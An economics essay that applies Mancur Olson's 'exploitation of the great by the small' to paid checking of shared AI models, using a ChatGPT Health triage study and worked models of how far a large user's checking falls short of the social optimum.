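# Exploitation of the great by the small in checking shared AI models

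## What checking a shared AI model gives to everyone who uses it

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that when everyone in a group benefits from something whether or not they helped pay for it, the member with the most at stake tends to bear most of the cost, while the others contribute little or nothing. He called this "exploitation of the great by the small". Checking shared AI models may be a new case of this pattern. Many people and organisations rely on the same few models. Finding where those models go wrong takes skilled work, and anyone who pays for that work and publishes the results helps all the other users too.

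### How one fault reaches many users

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers. The developer produces the file once, by training, and then runs copies of it for every customer. A hospital's symptom checker, a bank's help desk and a student's homework app may all use the same model. A model that many separate users rely on in this way is a *shared model*. If it tends to answer some kind of question wrongly, it will tend to do so for all of them. A doctor's blind spot, by contrast, harms only that doctor's patients, and other doctors probably have different blind spots.

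The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats such models as single points of failure. A few of them, mostly American or Chinese, underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education that together affect billions of people. OpenAI alone, the developer of ChatGPT, had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

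An organisation may have good reasons to pick the same model as everyone else and still add to the danger. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021, in work that *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises, that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgements would, because the failures coincide. Switching to a rival's model offers less protection than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models agree with one another more than with the correct answers, and that the problem is worse among larger models and among models from the same company. When somebody finds a fault in one model, it is therefore worth checking the others for it.

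### What checkers do

*Checking* is paid work to find out whether a model's outputs, or the properties its developer claims for it, are correct. The simplest way is to ask questions whose answers the checker already knows. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the replies against answers they had prepared. Many replies were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations.

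Checkers can also rerun the tests that a developer reports. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which is open to free users, performs about as well on health questions as the company's more expensive "Thinking" models. Part of the evidence comes from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with physician-written marking schemes. A hospital group that planned to rely on this claim could run HealthBench on the model and see whether the scores were similar.

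Other checkers start from one use, ask where a wrong answer would do the most harm, and look for wrong answers there. This usually takes people who know the use well, which is one reason checking costs money.

### A test of ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that, among other things, offers triage, or advice on how urgently to see a doctor. Two days later a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 patient cases and gave the service 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient passed on a remark such as a friend's reassurance. Three physicians had independently determined the right level of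 urgency for each case.

In cases that clearly called for the emergency department, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 answers, or 52%. It never made this mistake with textbook emergencies such as stroke. A banner offering a suicide crisis line appeared in all 16 versions of a case in which a patient had thought about taking pills, but in none of the 16 once the team added normal laboratory results to the same story.

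The team published its findings in *Nature Medicine* in February and put every case, prompt and answer online without restriction. People who had no part in the work began to use it. In March Lin, a physician writing for the American Academy of Family Physicians, passed the results on to family doctors in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The doctors could then warn their patients. A group in Australia ran the 60 cases through six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

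That second group, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), also gave reasons to be cautious about the 52% figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The figure is based on four written cases covering two illnesses, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. When the six other models received the original prompts for the same four cases, without the variations in race, sex and so on, they underestimated the urgency in 8 of 48 answers, all on a single asthma case. The original prompts had required a single letter from A to D. When the Australian group rewrote the cases as a patient might put them and let the models reply in ordinary prose, the failure rate on the four emergencies was 50%. It was 21% when the group asked for a one-letter reply to the same messages. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since someone has to decide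 which letter best matches a paragraph of advice.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so the original result still stands for that product as a finding about four cases in one answer format. Lin had repeated the 52% figure without mentioning how few cases it was based on. Publishing a check spreads its weaknesses as easily as its findings, but publication also let outsiders discover the weaknesses in this one.

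It is unclear whether the test led to a repair. In June OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when a person may need urgent care, and that the share of health answers with a flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. By then, more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. OpenAI credits the improvements to advances in its models and its own network of physicians, and does not mention the Mount Sinai test. A later comparison, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 answers on high-risk respiratory cases. The two tests used different cases, so their rates can't be compared to measure improvement, but the January figure is a poor guide to newer models.

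### Which results are collective goods

A *collective good* has two properties: one person's use of it takes nothing from anyone else's, and nobody can stop people who don't pay from using it. Clean air has both properties, while a dinner has neither, because whoever eats it leaves none for anyone else and the cook can refuse to serve it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some goods have only one of these properties. It is hard to keep people from catching ocean fish, but each catch leaves fewer for others. An academic journal can be read by one subscriber without taking anything from the rest, but its publisher can deny access to everyone who doesn't subscribe.

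Published findings about a shared model meet both conditions. Lin's readers could use the Mount Sinai results without leaving any less for the Australian group, and once the data were online, the Mount Sinai team could not have charged either of them. A developer's repairs to the model also meet both conditions, because every user gets the corrected answers without doing anything.

The second property can fail, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that whether people can be excluded from a good depends on technology, not logic. People once thought it was impossible to charge for broadcasts, but cable television made it possible. A developer could likewise reserve a repaired model for paying subscribers, and a company that runs its own downloaded copy gets no repair until it installs the repaired version. Repairs can also be narrow. After the *Guardian*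 reported in January 2026 that Google's AI search summaries gave misleading ranges for liver tests, Google removed the summaries for everyone, but only for the search phrases the newspaper had flagged, according to Android Authority.

Private test results are not collective goods. Suppose a bank tests a model on its own loan letters, finds that it misstates interest rates, and stops using it for that job without publishing the finding. The finding would be just as useful to a second bank, but that bank never sees it, so it must either pay for the same test or suffer the same errors.

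A report that goes only to the developer helps other users if the developer repairs the model, and otherwise helps nobody outside the company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting faults in AI and found that nine allow the person who reports a fault to disclose it publicly. The organisations that receive reports do not, by default, pass them on to other groups. Someone who finds a fault that affects several companies' models therefore has to report it to each company separately, and any company they miss may never learn of it.

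### An example with numbers

In this example, 76 users share a model. If nobody checked it, undiscovered faults would cost them a total of $100 million a year. One *large actor*, which could be the developer, a big customer or a government, bears 25% of that, or $25 million. Each of the 75 *small users* bears 1%, or $1 million. An hour of checking costs $200, and whoever pays for it publishes the results. These numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real model.

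A member's *stake share*, *F*, is the fraction of the group's total benefit from checking that goes to that member. Here *F* is 0.25 for the large actor and 0.01 for each small user. *T* is the number of hours of checking the group gets, whoever pays for them.

*Marginal benefit* is the gain from one more hour of checking. If that hour cuts the group's expected losses by $10,000, its marginal benefit is $10,000 for the group, $2,500 for the large actor and $100 for a small user. *Marginal cost* is the cost of one more hour, which in this example is always $200. A small user deciding alone would turn that hour down because it would be spending $200 to save $100, even though the group as a whole would save fifty times the cost.

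Checking tends to find the most damaging faults first and rarer ones later, so marginal benefit falls as *T* grows. The *social optimum* is the amount of checking at which all users' combined marginal benefit has fallen to the marginal cost. By that standard, an hour that saves the group $300 is still worth buying, even though it saves the large actor only $75 and each small user $3.

*Free-riding* means using the results of others' checking without helping to pay for it. A small user free-rides if it reads the large actor's published findings and stops using the model for the tasks where it fails, but never pays for an hour of checking itself. It need not be acting in bad faith, since it has little reason to spend $200 on an hour when it has only $3, or even $100, at stake. The problem gets worse as the number of users grows. David Hume, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,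 observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

An *equilibrium* is a situation in which each party is doing the best it can for itself, given what the others are doing. Suppose the large actor pays for all the checking and stops, as Olson's theory predicts, once another hour would save it less than $200. That hour would save a small user less than $8, so no small user will buy it either, and nobody has a reason to change what they are doing.

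How far does the amount of checking at that point fall short of the social optimum? Is the small users' free-riding the reason, so that the group would get more checking if they contributed?

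## How far one large actor's checking falls short

A large actor that bears a quarter of the losses stops paying for checks when one more hour would still save the group $800, four times the cost of that hour. The factor of four comes from a short derivation in Olson's book. The harm from stopping early depends on how quickly the faults worth finding run out as checking continues, and recent tests of AI models give some evidence about that.

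### Olson's derivation

Olson used the example of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. *T* is the size of the rebate per dollar of property, and *Vg* is what the rebate is worth to all the owners together. An owner with a fraction *F* of the property gets the same fraction of the gain. If that owner alone pays the total cost of the lobbying, *C*, the owner's advantage, *A*, is

A = F × Vg − C

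It pays to lobby for a slightly larger rebate whenever this adds more to F × Vg than to C. The best place to stop is where the two additions are equal:

F × dVg/dT = dC/dT

Here dVg/dT is the group's marginal benefit and dC/dT is the marginal cost. For a shared model, *T* is hours of checking and the marginal cost is $200. With *F* at 0.25, the equation holds when the group's marginal benefit is $800, because a quarter of $800 is $200. This is the large actor's *private stopping point*. In the same symbols, the social optimum is where

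dVg/dT = dC/dT

At the private stopping point, by contrast, the group's marginal benefit is always 1/F times the marginal cost.

The amounts of checking that members buy separately don't add up to the social optimum, even though the members' shares of the benefit add up to one. Olson warned against assuming that they do, with each member paying in proportion to its benefit. The total falls short because every hour that one member buys also benefits the others. Suppose a second user bore 20% of the losses. That user would pay for another hour only if it saved the group at least $1,000, but after the large actor's checking, another hour would save only $800. The second user therefore buys nothing, and neither does anyone with a smaller share.

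The equation gives the best amount for a member to buy if it buys any. Buying none may still be better, because the first unit of a collective good is often expensive. Lobbyists may have to set up an organisation before they can lobby, and checkers have to write test cases and hire people who know the subject before they can find a fault. Olson's condition is that, at the private stopping point,

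F > C/Vg

Multiplying both sides by Vg shows that the member's own gain, F × Vg, is larger than the total cost. If at least one member meets this condition, the group can expect to get some of the good without agreement or compulsion. Olson called such a group *privileged*.

Two more of Olson's claims follow from the derivation. A group falls further short of its optimum when its largest *F* is smaller. And a group with unequal members does better than an otherwise identical group with equal members, because someone in it has a larger *F*. The owner of a vast estate has more to gain from a tax cut than the owner of a cottage, and so will push for a bigger cut.

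Voluntary action can reach the optimum only if the members share the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as they share its benefit. In the example of 76 users, the large actor would pay $50 towards each $200 hour and the 75 small users would pay $2 each. All would then want checking to continue until another hour would save the group only $200. Under any other split, at least one member pays a larger share of the cost than it gets of the benefit, and that member wants to stop early. Olson pointed to farms where a landlord and a tenant divide the crop. The tenant supplies the labour and fertiliser but keeps only part of what they produce, and so uses less of both than would be best for tenant and landlord together. The landlord skimps on buildings and drainage for the same reason.

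### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser applied the argument to two imaginary countries. Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis pay the same price for a unit of defence, but Big Atlantis values it more. If each country acted alone, Big Atlantis would buy an amount B1 and Little Atlantis a smaller amount, L1.

Suppose they become allies and each keeps buying what it bought before. Each now enjoys B1 plus L1, and the last unit is worth less to each than it costs, so both cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting once the total falls to B1. Little Atlantis never wanted more than L1, so it has no reason to spend anything while the total is above L1. In the only equilibrium, Big Atlantis buys B1 and Little Atlantis buys nothing.

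This version ignores income effects, meaning changes in how much defence a country wants when its ally's spending leaves it richer or poorer. With income effects the split is less extreme, though Big Atlantis still pays more than its share. Olson and Zeckhauser found a special case in which allies share the burden in proportion, but no case in which allies who act independently buy enough defence, provided that they would still value more of it. They buy too little because each ally compares the price of another unit with its own benefit, while the optimum requires comparing it with the combined benefit to all the allies.

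Olson and Zeckhauser also assumed that a unit costs every ally the same. Costs differ in practice, but they expected much larger differences in what allies would pay for another unit. The same is true in the shared-model example. When the large actor stops checking, another hour is worth $8 to a small user, who would buy it only if it could do for $8 the work that costs the large actor $200.

### The shortfall in hours and dollars

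To work out how many hours are missing, one needs a curve for the *remaining loss*, the expected harm from faults that checking has not yet found. The simplest assumption is that each hour of checking removes the same fraction, *k*, of whatever loss is left. If *D* is the loss with no checking at all, the remaining loss after *T* hours is

D × e^(−kT)

In the example *D* is $100 million. Let *k* be 0.001, so that each hour of checking removes about 0.1% of the remaining harm. The first hour then saves the group about $100,000, and the marginal benefit halves roughly every 693 hours. This assumes that somebody acts on each finding, by repairing the model or no longer using it for that task. Olson let the cost of each further unit rise. Here every hour costs the same but prevents less harm than the last, so the cost of preventing each further dollar of harm also rises.

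The marginal benefit on this curve is kD × e^(−kT). Setting it equal to the cost of an hour, *c*, and solving for *T* gives

social optimum = (1/k) × ln(kD/c)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *c* at $200, kD/c is 500, and the social optimum is 6,215 hours. The large actor counts only the fraction *F* of each saving, so

private stopping point = (1/k) × ln(kFD/c)

which is 4,828 hours when *F* is 0.25. Subtracting the second from the first gives the *shortfall*:

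shortfall = (1/k) × ln(1/F)

or 1,386 hours before rounding. *D* and *c* have dropped out. If better tools cut the cost of an hour from $200 to $60, the social optimum and the private stopping point would both move up by 1,204 hours, and the distance between them would stay the same. The formula holds as long as the large actor does some checking.

The remaining loss is c/k, or $200,000, at the social optimum and c/(kF), or $800,000, at the private stopping point. Stopping early therefore costs the users an additional $600,000 in harm. It saves the $277,000 that the skipped hours of checking would have cost, so the net social cost is about $323,000.

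The large actor skips 22% of the hours of checking worth buying, but its checking still removes 99.2% of the original $100 million loss, compared with 99.8% at the optimum. The table shows results on the same curve for groups whose largest member has a smaller stake.

| Largest stake share | Hours of checking | Shortfall in hours | Remaining loss | Net social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4,828 | 1,386 | $0.8 million | $0.3 million |
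| 5% | 3,219 | 2,996 | $4 million | $3.2 million |
| 1% | 1,609 | 4,605 | $20 million | $18.9 million |
| Below 0.2% | 0 | 6,215 | $100 million | $98.6 million |

The hours of checking fall slowly as the largest member's share shrinks, but the remaining loss rises in inverse proportion to that share. Below 0.2% nobody checks, because even the first hour, which saves the group $100,000, saves the largest member less than the $200 it costs. A thousand users with equal stakes of 0.1% would therefore suffer the full $100 million of harm, although about $1.2 million of checking would prevent nearly all of it.

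The example supports Olson's claim about unequal groups. If its 76 users had equal stakes of about 1.3% each, the group would get 1,884 hours of checking, whether one member or several paid for them. The remaining loss would be $15.2 million instead of $0.8 million.

The formulas also show that the problem gets worse as a model gains users, because new users can raise the socially optimal amount of checking without giving anyone a reason to do more of it. The private stopping point depends on *F* × *D*, which is the large actor's own stake in dollars. Suppose another 100 small users adopt the model, each with $1 million at risk. *D* doubles to $200 million and *F* halves to 12.5%, so the large actor still has $25 million at stake and still buys 4,828 hours, while the social optimum rises to 6,908.

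Start-up costs matter most when no member is large. For the large actor, 4,828 hours of checking cost $966,000 and prevent $99.2 million of harm, so C/Vg is about 0.01, far below its *F* of 0.25. Adding $1 million to set up a testing team raises C/Vg to 0.02, still far below *F*. If the largest member had only a 1% share, it would buy 1,609 hours for $322,000 and prevent $80 million of harm, and C/Vg would be 0.004 without start-up costs. The extra $1 million would raise C/Vg to 0.017, above its *F* of 0.01. The member would then be better off not checking, and the group would lose $80 million of protection that would have cost $1.3 million.

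These figures reproduce the story of the two Atlantises. Alone, the large actor would buy 4,828 hours and a small user 1,609. If both did, the total would be 6,437 hours, and the last hour would save the large actor $40 and the small user $1.60. Suppose the large actor cuts back first, to 3,219 hours, returning the total to 4,828. The small user's 1,609 hours are now a waste of its money, since the last of them saves it only $8. When the small user stops, the total drops to 3,219 and another hour is worth $1,000 to the large actor, which goes back to buying all 4,828.

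The large actor pays 100% of the cost for 25% of the benefit. This disproportion is all that Olson meant by "exploitation". He regretted the word's moral overtones and wrote that "no general moral conclusions can follow from a purely logical analysis". The large actor also gains $23.8 million from the arrangement, because it pays $966,000 for checking and suffers $200,000 of remaining harm instead of losing $25 million. Each small user gains $992,000 and pays nothing.

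### When returns fall more slowly

So far each hour of checking has removed a fixed fraction of the remaining loss, so the value of an additional hour falls quickly. After 6,215 hours, another hour is worth one five-hundredth as much as the first. If the value fell more gradually, the large actor would stop much further short of the social optimum, because the group's marginal benefit would take many more hours to fall from $800 to $200.

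A common way to describe a gradual decline is a *power law*, in which marginal benefit is proportional to T^(−b). A larger *b* means a faster decline. When *b* is 1, doubling the hours halves the value of the next one; when *b* is 2, doubling the hours cuts it to a quarter. If the marginal benefit is M × T^(−b) for some constant *M*, the social optimum is (M/c)^(1/b) and the private stopping point is (FM/c)^(1/b). Dividing the second by the first gives

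large actor's share of the optimal hours = F^(1/b)

For a large actor with a 25% stake, this is 6% when *b* is 0.5, 25% when *b* is 1, and 50% when *b* is 2. On the exponential curve, the same actor did 78%. So knowing who has the largest stake isn't enough to tell how serious the shortfall is.

The lowest of these figures could describe only part of the process. If *b* is 1 or less, the total harm prevented grows without limit as checking continues, but there is only $100 million of harm to prevent, so at some point the returns would have to fall faster. A power law for the remaining loss avoids this problem. If the remaining loss eventually falls in proportion to T^(−a), the marginal benefit falls in proportion to T^(−(a+1)), so *b* equals a + 1 and is always above 1.

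The next table compares three curves that each start with a $100 million loss and save $100,000 in the first hour. The power-law curves are D/(1 + T/1,000) for *a* = 1 and D/(1 + T/500)^0.5 for *a* = 0.5. The added 1 keeps the value of the first hour finite, but makes the shares of optimal hours differ from F^(1/b) by a percentage point or two.

| How remaining loss falls | Social optimum (hours) | Large actor's hours | Share of optimum | Loss left at optimum | Loss left by large actor | Net social cost |
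|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6,215 | 4,828 | 78% | $0.2 million | $0.8 million | $0.3 million |
| Power law, *a* = 1 | 21,361 | 10,180 | 48% | $4.5 million | $8.9 million | $2.2 million |
| Power law, *a* = 0.5 | 30,998 | 12,000 | 39% | $12.6 million | $20.0 million | $3.6 million |

With slower returns, the large actor buys more than twice as many hours of checking as before but falls further short of the optimum. The net social cost is seven to eleven times higher. Much of the remaining harm would exist even at the optimum, because finding the last faults costs more than the harm it would prevent. With *a* at 0.5, stopping early accounts for $7.4 million of the $20 million in harm that the large actor leaves.

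There is good reason to expect something like a power law, because some faults are much harder to find than others. Suppose half of the $100 million comes from faults that checking removes at 0.2% an hour, and half from faults that it removes at 0.02% an hour. After 5,000 hours, about $2,300 of the first half remains, and $18.4 million of the second. A checker who assumed one average rate for all faults would have expected about $400,000 to remain in total.

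With many levels of difficulty instead of two, the mixture can become a power law. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows this for language models that attempt the same problems repeatedly. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that it still hasn't solved it after *n* attempts is (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially. But *p* varies between problems. When its distribution follows a power law near zero, among the hardest problems, the average failure rate across problems also follows a power law in *n*. The same mathematics applies to checking, with "finding a fault" in place of "solving a problem". If the share of harm from faults with discovery rate *p* is proportional to p^(a−1) when *p* is small, the remaining loss eventually falls as T^(−a).

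### How quickly testing turns up new faults

The exponential curve results when all faults are equally easy to find. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) simulated a program with 20 bugs, each of which users were equally likely to run into. The chance that the next report would concern a bug nobody had seen was 0.277 after 25 bug reports, 0.077 after 50 and 0.006 after 100. The simulation was used to test a statistical method, and it shows how fast checking would succeed if all the faults in an AI model were equally easy to find.

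Real failures of AI agents look quite different. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) used 4,961 sessions in which people worked with AI coding agents on public software projects. They had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the 993 sessions that earlier scores had marked as unsuccessful. The model found a concrete failure in 738 of them, and the researchers sorted its descriptions into 538 types. With 738 failures spread over 538 types, at least 338 of the types must have occurred only once.

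Li and colleagues then simulated a developer testing an agent on sessions drawn at random from this pool. At the start, the chance that the next session would contain an unfamiliar type of failure was about 0.15. Over 3,000 sessions, which would include roughly 450 failures, that chance fell slowly to below 0.1. In the 20-bug program, 100 reports had cut the chance of a surprise by more than 99%. A developer who wanted statistical assurance that the chance was below 0.1 needed 3,045 sessions on average, although some of those sessions were needed to establish confidence rather than to find the failures.

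These results are evidence against a fast exponential decline, but they can't establish that the true curve is a power law. The simulated developer draws from a fixed pool whose rarest failure occurs once in 4,961 sessions. With enough draws, the developer will find every failure in the pool, and the decline will be exponential at the end. Real users could encounter far rarer failures that the pool doesn't include. A one-in-a-million failure would occur several times a day in a service with millions of daily sessions.

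The number of types also depends on how incidents are grouped, and a second method gave 451 types instead of 538. Li and colleagues instructed the model to treat two incidents as the same type if the same concrete measure could detect or prevent both. This suits the present question because a repair then removes the whole type. But their analysis gives every failure the same weight, so a deleted database counts no more than a clumsy edit, and a rare failure that does enormous damage would barely affect the curve. If the rarest faults are also the most harmful, the remaining loss falls more slowly than the chance of meeting a new type of failure.

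*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) starts from the more hopeful observation that a few recurring patterns account for most language-model failures. It proposes that, within one field of use, the number of failure types found grows at most logarithmically with the number of failures examined. At that rate, going from 100 failures to 1,000 would reveal about as many new types as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

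If the number of known failure types grows as the logarithm of *T*, new types appear at a rate proportional to 1/*T*. That rate is also the chance that the next failure is of an unknown type. If all types do equal harm each time they occur, the remaining loss is therefore proportional to 1/*T*, which is the power law with *a* = 1. A large actor with a 25% stake would then do about half of the optimal checking. This is well below the 78% under the exponential curve, even though logarithmic growth is a relatively optimistic assumption.

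The logarithm is an assumption, however. *The Architecture of Errors* reports how many types people found in various collections of failures, and it acknowledges that these totals are not discovery curves. Getting a curve would require taking samples of increasing size from one field of use and counting the types in each.

Faults can stay hidden because developers often test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts but collect only a few answers to each. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt which produces no failures in a few tries may produce one in later tries, since the model's answers vary. Trying every prompt many more times would reveal more of these failures but would be expensive. The paper instead proposes predicting, from the prompt and its first few answers, which apparently safe prompts are most likely to fail,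 and using the remaining tries on those. On AIR-Bench, a set of test prompts, this method found more hidden failures for the same budget.

Better targeting of this kind helps on either curve. If it doubled *k* in the exponential example, the shortfall would drop from 1,386 hours to 693, and the large actor would leave $400,000 of harm instead of $800,000. That would still be four times as much harm as would remain at the optimum. Li and colleagues drew their sessions at random, so a skilled tester who looked first where failures were likely or dangerous would probably see quicker returns than they did, at least early on.

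On narrow tasks the exponential curve may be more accurate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on mathematics problems generated from templates, so that only the details varied. When the answer was a majority vote among eight attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, made no mistakes on five of the templates within a budget of 100,000 tests. When models failed, the failures clustered on certain inputs, and the clustering grew stronger with more votes. A checker who finds those inputs has found most of the failures. A bank that uses a model only to extract account numbers from a standard form might be in a similar position.

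For general-purpose use, the evidence favours a slower decline. If the remaining loss falls as T^(−a) with *a* between 0 and 1, a large actor with a quarter of the stake does 25% to 50% of the checking that would be best for everyone. This range is an inference from how slowly losses fell in one collection of coding sessions and from the mathematics of mixed difficulty, and a direct measurement could change it.

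Developers already have much of the data for such a measurement. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas show that dividing the number of faults reported exactly once by the total number of reports gives a slightly cautious estimate of the chance that the next user meets an undiscovered fault. In their 20-bug program, the estimate after 25 reports averaged 0.293, against a true value of 0.277. A developer could compute this ratio as user reports come in and plot it against the number of reports. If the ratio's logarithm falls along a straight line, the returns are exponential. If the line is straight only when both axes are logarithmic, the returns follow a power law, and the slope gives *a*.

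## Whether free-riding by small users lowers the total

A small user that free-rides does no checking of its own and pays nothing towards the large actor's next hour of checking. If small users began checking for themselves, the large actor would cut back, and the group might get no more checking than before. The group could get all 1,386 hours it is missing if small users instead helped to pay for the large actor's next hour.

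### When small users do their own checking

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, modelled programmers and system administrators whose combined effort determines how reliable a computer system is. Two people put in effort x1 and x2. The system works with probability P, which rises with the total, x1 + x2, but by less and less. A working system is worth v1 to the first person, who pays c1 for each unit of effort. That person's expected payoff is

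v1 × P(x1 + x2) − c1 × x1

and it is highest where

v1 × P′(x1 + x2) = c1

Here P′ is the gain in probability from one more unit of effort. The equation depends only on total effort, so the first person has a target for the total and supplies whatever the other does not. Each extra unit from one person leads the other to do one unit less, until the other is doing nothing. Economists call this complete *crowding out*.

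The users of a shared model are in the same position, where v is a user's stake in dollars and P is the fraction of harm that checking prevents. The large actor's target is 4,828 hours and a small user's is 1,609. Suppose one small user does 1,000 hours anyway, perhaps because a regulator insists, and publishes the results. The large actor then cuts its own checking from 4,828 hours to 3,828. The total is still 4,828 hours and the users still suffer $800,000 of harm, but $200,000 of the cost of checking has shifted from the large actor to the small user.

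The total stays at 4,828 hours even if more small users join in. If all 75 did 60 hours each, they would supply 4,500 hours and the large actor would do the other 328.

Varian concludes that the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of reliability, and that everyone else free-rides. The level is always too low, but not because the others do nothing. In the shared-model example, their idleness prevents waste. If every user did as much checking as it would do alone, they would do a total of about 125,500 hours, twenty times the social optimum. That would cost $25.1 million and prevent at most the $800,000 of harm that remains after the large actor's checking.

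The large actor stops after hour 4,828 because the small users offer it none of the $600 that the next hour would save them in total. If they paid $150 of the cost, it would continue. This lack of payment accounts for the entire shortfall. A large actor that received everyone else's gains as payment would act as if its stake share were 1, and at that value the formula (1/k) × ln(1/F) gives a shortfall of zero.

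Varian points to a further loss, which is that the person with the most to gain may not be the one who can do the work most cheaply. Suppose one small user employs specialists who can check the model for $100 an hour. Its own target is still only 2,303 hours, so it does nothing, and the large actor spends $966,000 on work that the specialists could have done for half as much. The large actor would do better to hire the specialists, and at $100 an hour it would buy 5,521 hours.

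Olson blamed part of the shortfall on free hours. He wrote that what a member receives free from others "will further reduce his incentive to provide more of that good", and concluded that larger groups fall further short. He was right about the incentive, since the large actor's 4,828 hours cut the value of another hour to a small user from $1,000 to $8. But a stronger incentive for the small user could not have raised the total, because the large actor has the higher target and would have supplied only the remaining hours needed to reach it. The large actor receives no free hours, and its target is too low because it ignores the benefits to others. Free hours therefore affect who does the checking but do not cause the shortfall.

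Complete crowding out depends on the strong assumptions that everyone chooses at the same time, one member's hour is as good as another's, and members weigh costs and benefits purely in money. Olson had doubts about the last assumption.

### When paying leaves a member poorer

In a footnote, Olson called the case in which the largest member pays for everything "much too simple". A member that has spent heavily on a collective good has less money left, so it values each remaining dollar more and wants to stop sooner. A member that gets the good free is better off and may want to spend part of that gain on more of the good. These income effects spread the cost more widely.

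Buchholz and Sandler (2016), in *Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy*, give an example with three people whose incomes are 1, 2 and 3. Each divides their income between private consumption, *x*, and payments for a collective good that costs 1 per unit. *G* is the total amount of the good, and each person's satisfaction is x × G. Anyone who pays for the good does best by paying until x equals G, because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal.

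If the people with incomes of 2 and 3 both pay, each keeps an amount equal to G, and their payments add up to G. Their combined income of 5 is therefore three times G, so G is 5/3. The person with an income of 2 pays 1/3, and the person with an income of 3 pays 4/3. The poorest person pays nothing because their private consumption of 1 is already less than G.

The social optimum in this example is 3. Another unit of the good is worth x/G to each person, measured in private consumption. At the optimum, these values add up to the unit's cost of 1, so the three people's total private consumption equals G, and half of their total income of 6 goes to the good.

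If the richest person paid alone, they would spend half their income and the total would be 3/2. When the middle person pays 1/3, the richest person cuts their own payment by half that amount, so the total rises by only 1/6, to 5/3.

So with income effects, a member that contributes nothing can lower the total, though the amounts are modest here. If the middle person stopped paying, the shortfall would grow from 4/3 to 3/2. If a law made the poorest person pay 1/3, the total would rise by only 1/9, because the two other payers would cut back. Most of the shortfall would remain even if everyone paid something.

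How much of this carries over to AI checking depends on what an organisation does with the money it saves. When somebody else does an hour of checking that a company would have paid for, the company has $200 to spend as it likes. If it spends a fraction *m* of any additional income on checking, crowding out is 1 − m. In Buchholz and Sandler's example *m* is a half, but for a large company it would probably be much lower. If the company put two cents of each additional dollar into checking, a small user's 1,000 hours would lead it to cut 980 of its own, and the total would rise by 20. Varian sets income effects aside for computer systems because he expects costs, benefits and the probability of failure to matter much more. If a government testing institute can spend its budget only on checking, it will use the hours it saves to check something else, and there may be no crowding out at all.

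The richest member sometimes pays nothing. Buchholz and Sandler keep the incomes at 1, 2 and 3 but let the poorest person care most about the good and the richest care least. The poorest then pays 2/5, the middle person 1/5 and the richest nothing. In another of their examples, all three care equally, but the poorest gets six times as much of the good per unit of spending as the richest, and the richest again pays nothing. A wealthy company that uses a chatbot only to draft memos might similarly leave the checking to a small clinic whose patients depend on the same chatbot. The clinic would then be the large actor for that chatbot, because it has more at stake.

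### When money moves between members

*The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) proves that giving a richer or keener member more of the money does not get a group more checking, as long as the money moves only among people who already pay. The proof starts from the fact that, at given prices, the amount each payer spends on itself depends only on the total amount of the collective good, G. In the three-person example, each payer keeps exactly G. Adding up the payers' budgets then gives an equation that contains their combined income and G but no individual incomes, so the combined income determines the total, however the payers divide it.

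For instance, if the richest person gives 1/5 to the middle person, the middle person's payment rises from 1/3 to 8/15 and the richest person's falls from 4/3 to 17/15. The total is still 5/3, and both consume what they consumed before. Economists call this result *neutrality*, and it holds even when the payers have different tastes.

Warr's proof requires that there is only one public good and that nobody loses more money in the transfer than they were paying towards that good. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that larger transfers can change who pays, which changes the total. A transfer from someone who pays nothing also changes the total. For example, if the poorest person gives 1/5 to the richest, the total rises by 1/15.

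Two organisations that already check a model will therefore not produce more checking by splitting the cost differently. Additional checking has to be funded by users who now pay nothing, with money they would otherwise have spent on something else.

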